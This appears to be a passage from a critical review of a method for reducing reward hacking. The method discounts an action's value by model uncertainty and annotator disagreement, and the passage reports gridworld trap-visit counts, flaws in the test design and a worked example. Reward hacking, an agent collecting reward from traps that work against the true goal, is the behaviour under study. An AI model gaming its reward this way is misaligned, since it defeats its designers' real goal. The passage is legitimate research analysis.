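*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also combines the two uncertainties, but applies them when a policy chooses its actions, where pessimism has a clearer purpose. If $\mu$ is the average estimated value of an action, $\sigma_m$ the spread of the value estimates and $\sigma_h$ the spread of the annotators' ratings, the policy ranks actions by

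$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}.$$

The main experiments use small grids where some squares are traps. A trap gives the agent a reward but counts against the true goal. Unlike in TUR-DPO, an ablation separates the two terms. An ordinary agent visited the traps about 16 times per episode. Discounting for model uncertainty alone reduced this to 4, discounting for annotator disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and doing both reduced it to nearly zero. An agent that measured both uncertainties without discounting for them still made 13.5 visits.

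The test design favoured the annotator term. The experimenter programmed three simulated annotators, one to rate traps consistently low, one to find them moderately appealing and one to rate them erratically, so their disagreement was greatest on the traps. Real annotators may agree about a harmful response and disagree about a harmless one. The formula also shares a weakness with the multiplicative penalty, because dividing a negative value by a number above 1 raises it.

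Even in policy optimisation, noise in people's judgements justifies caution only under further assumptions. Suppose half of readers would rate blunt comments on a first novel at 10 and the other half at 2, while everyone would rate a bland reply at 4. The blunt comments have the higher average, 6, but their spread is 4. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and no model uncertainty, their score falls to 2, so the policy chooses the bland reply, which still scores 4. A thousand more ratings would make the average more certain but would not reduce the penalty, because the spread would still be 4.
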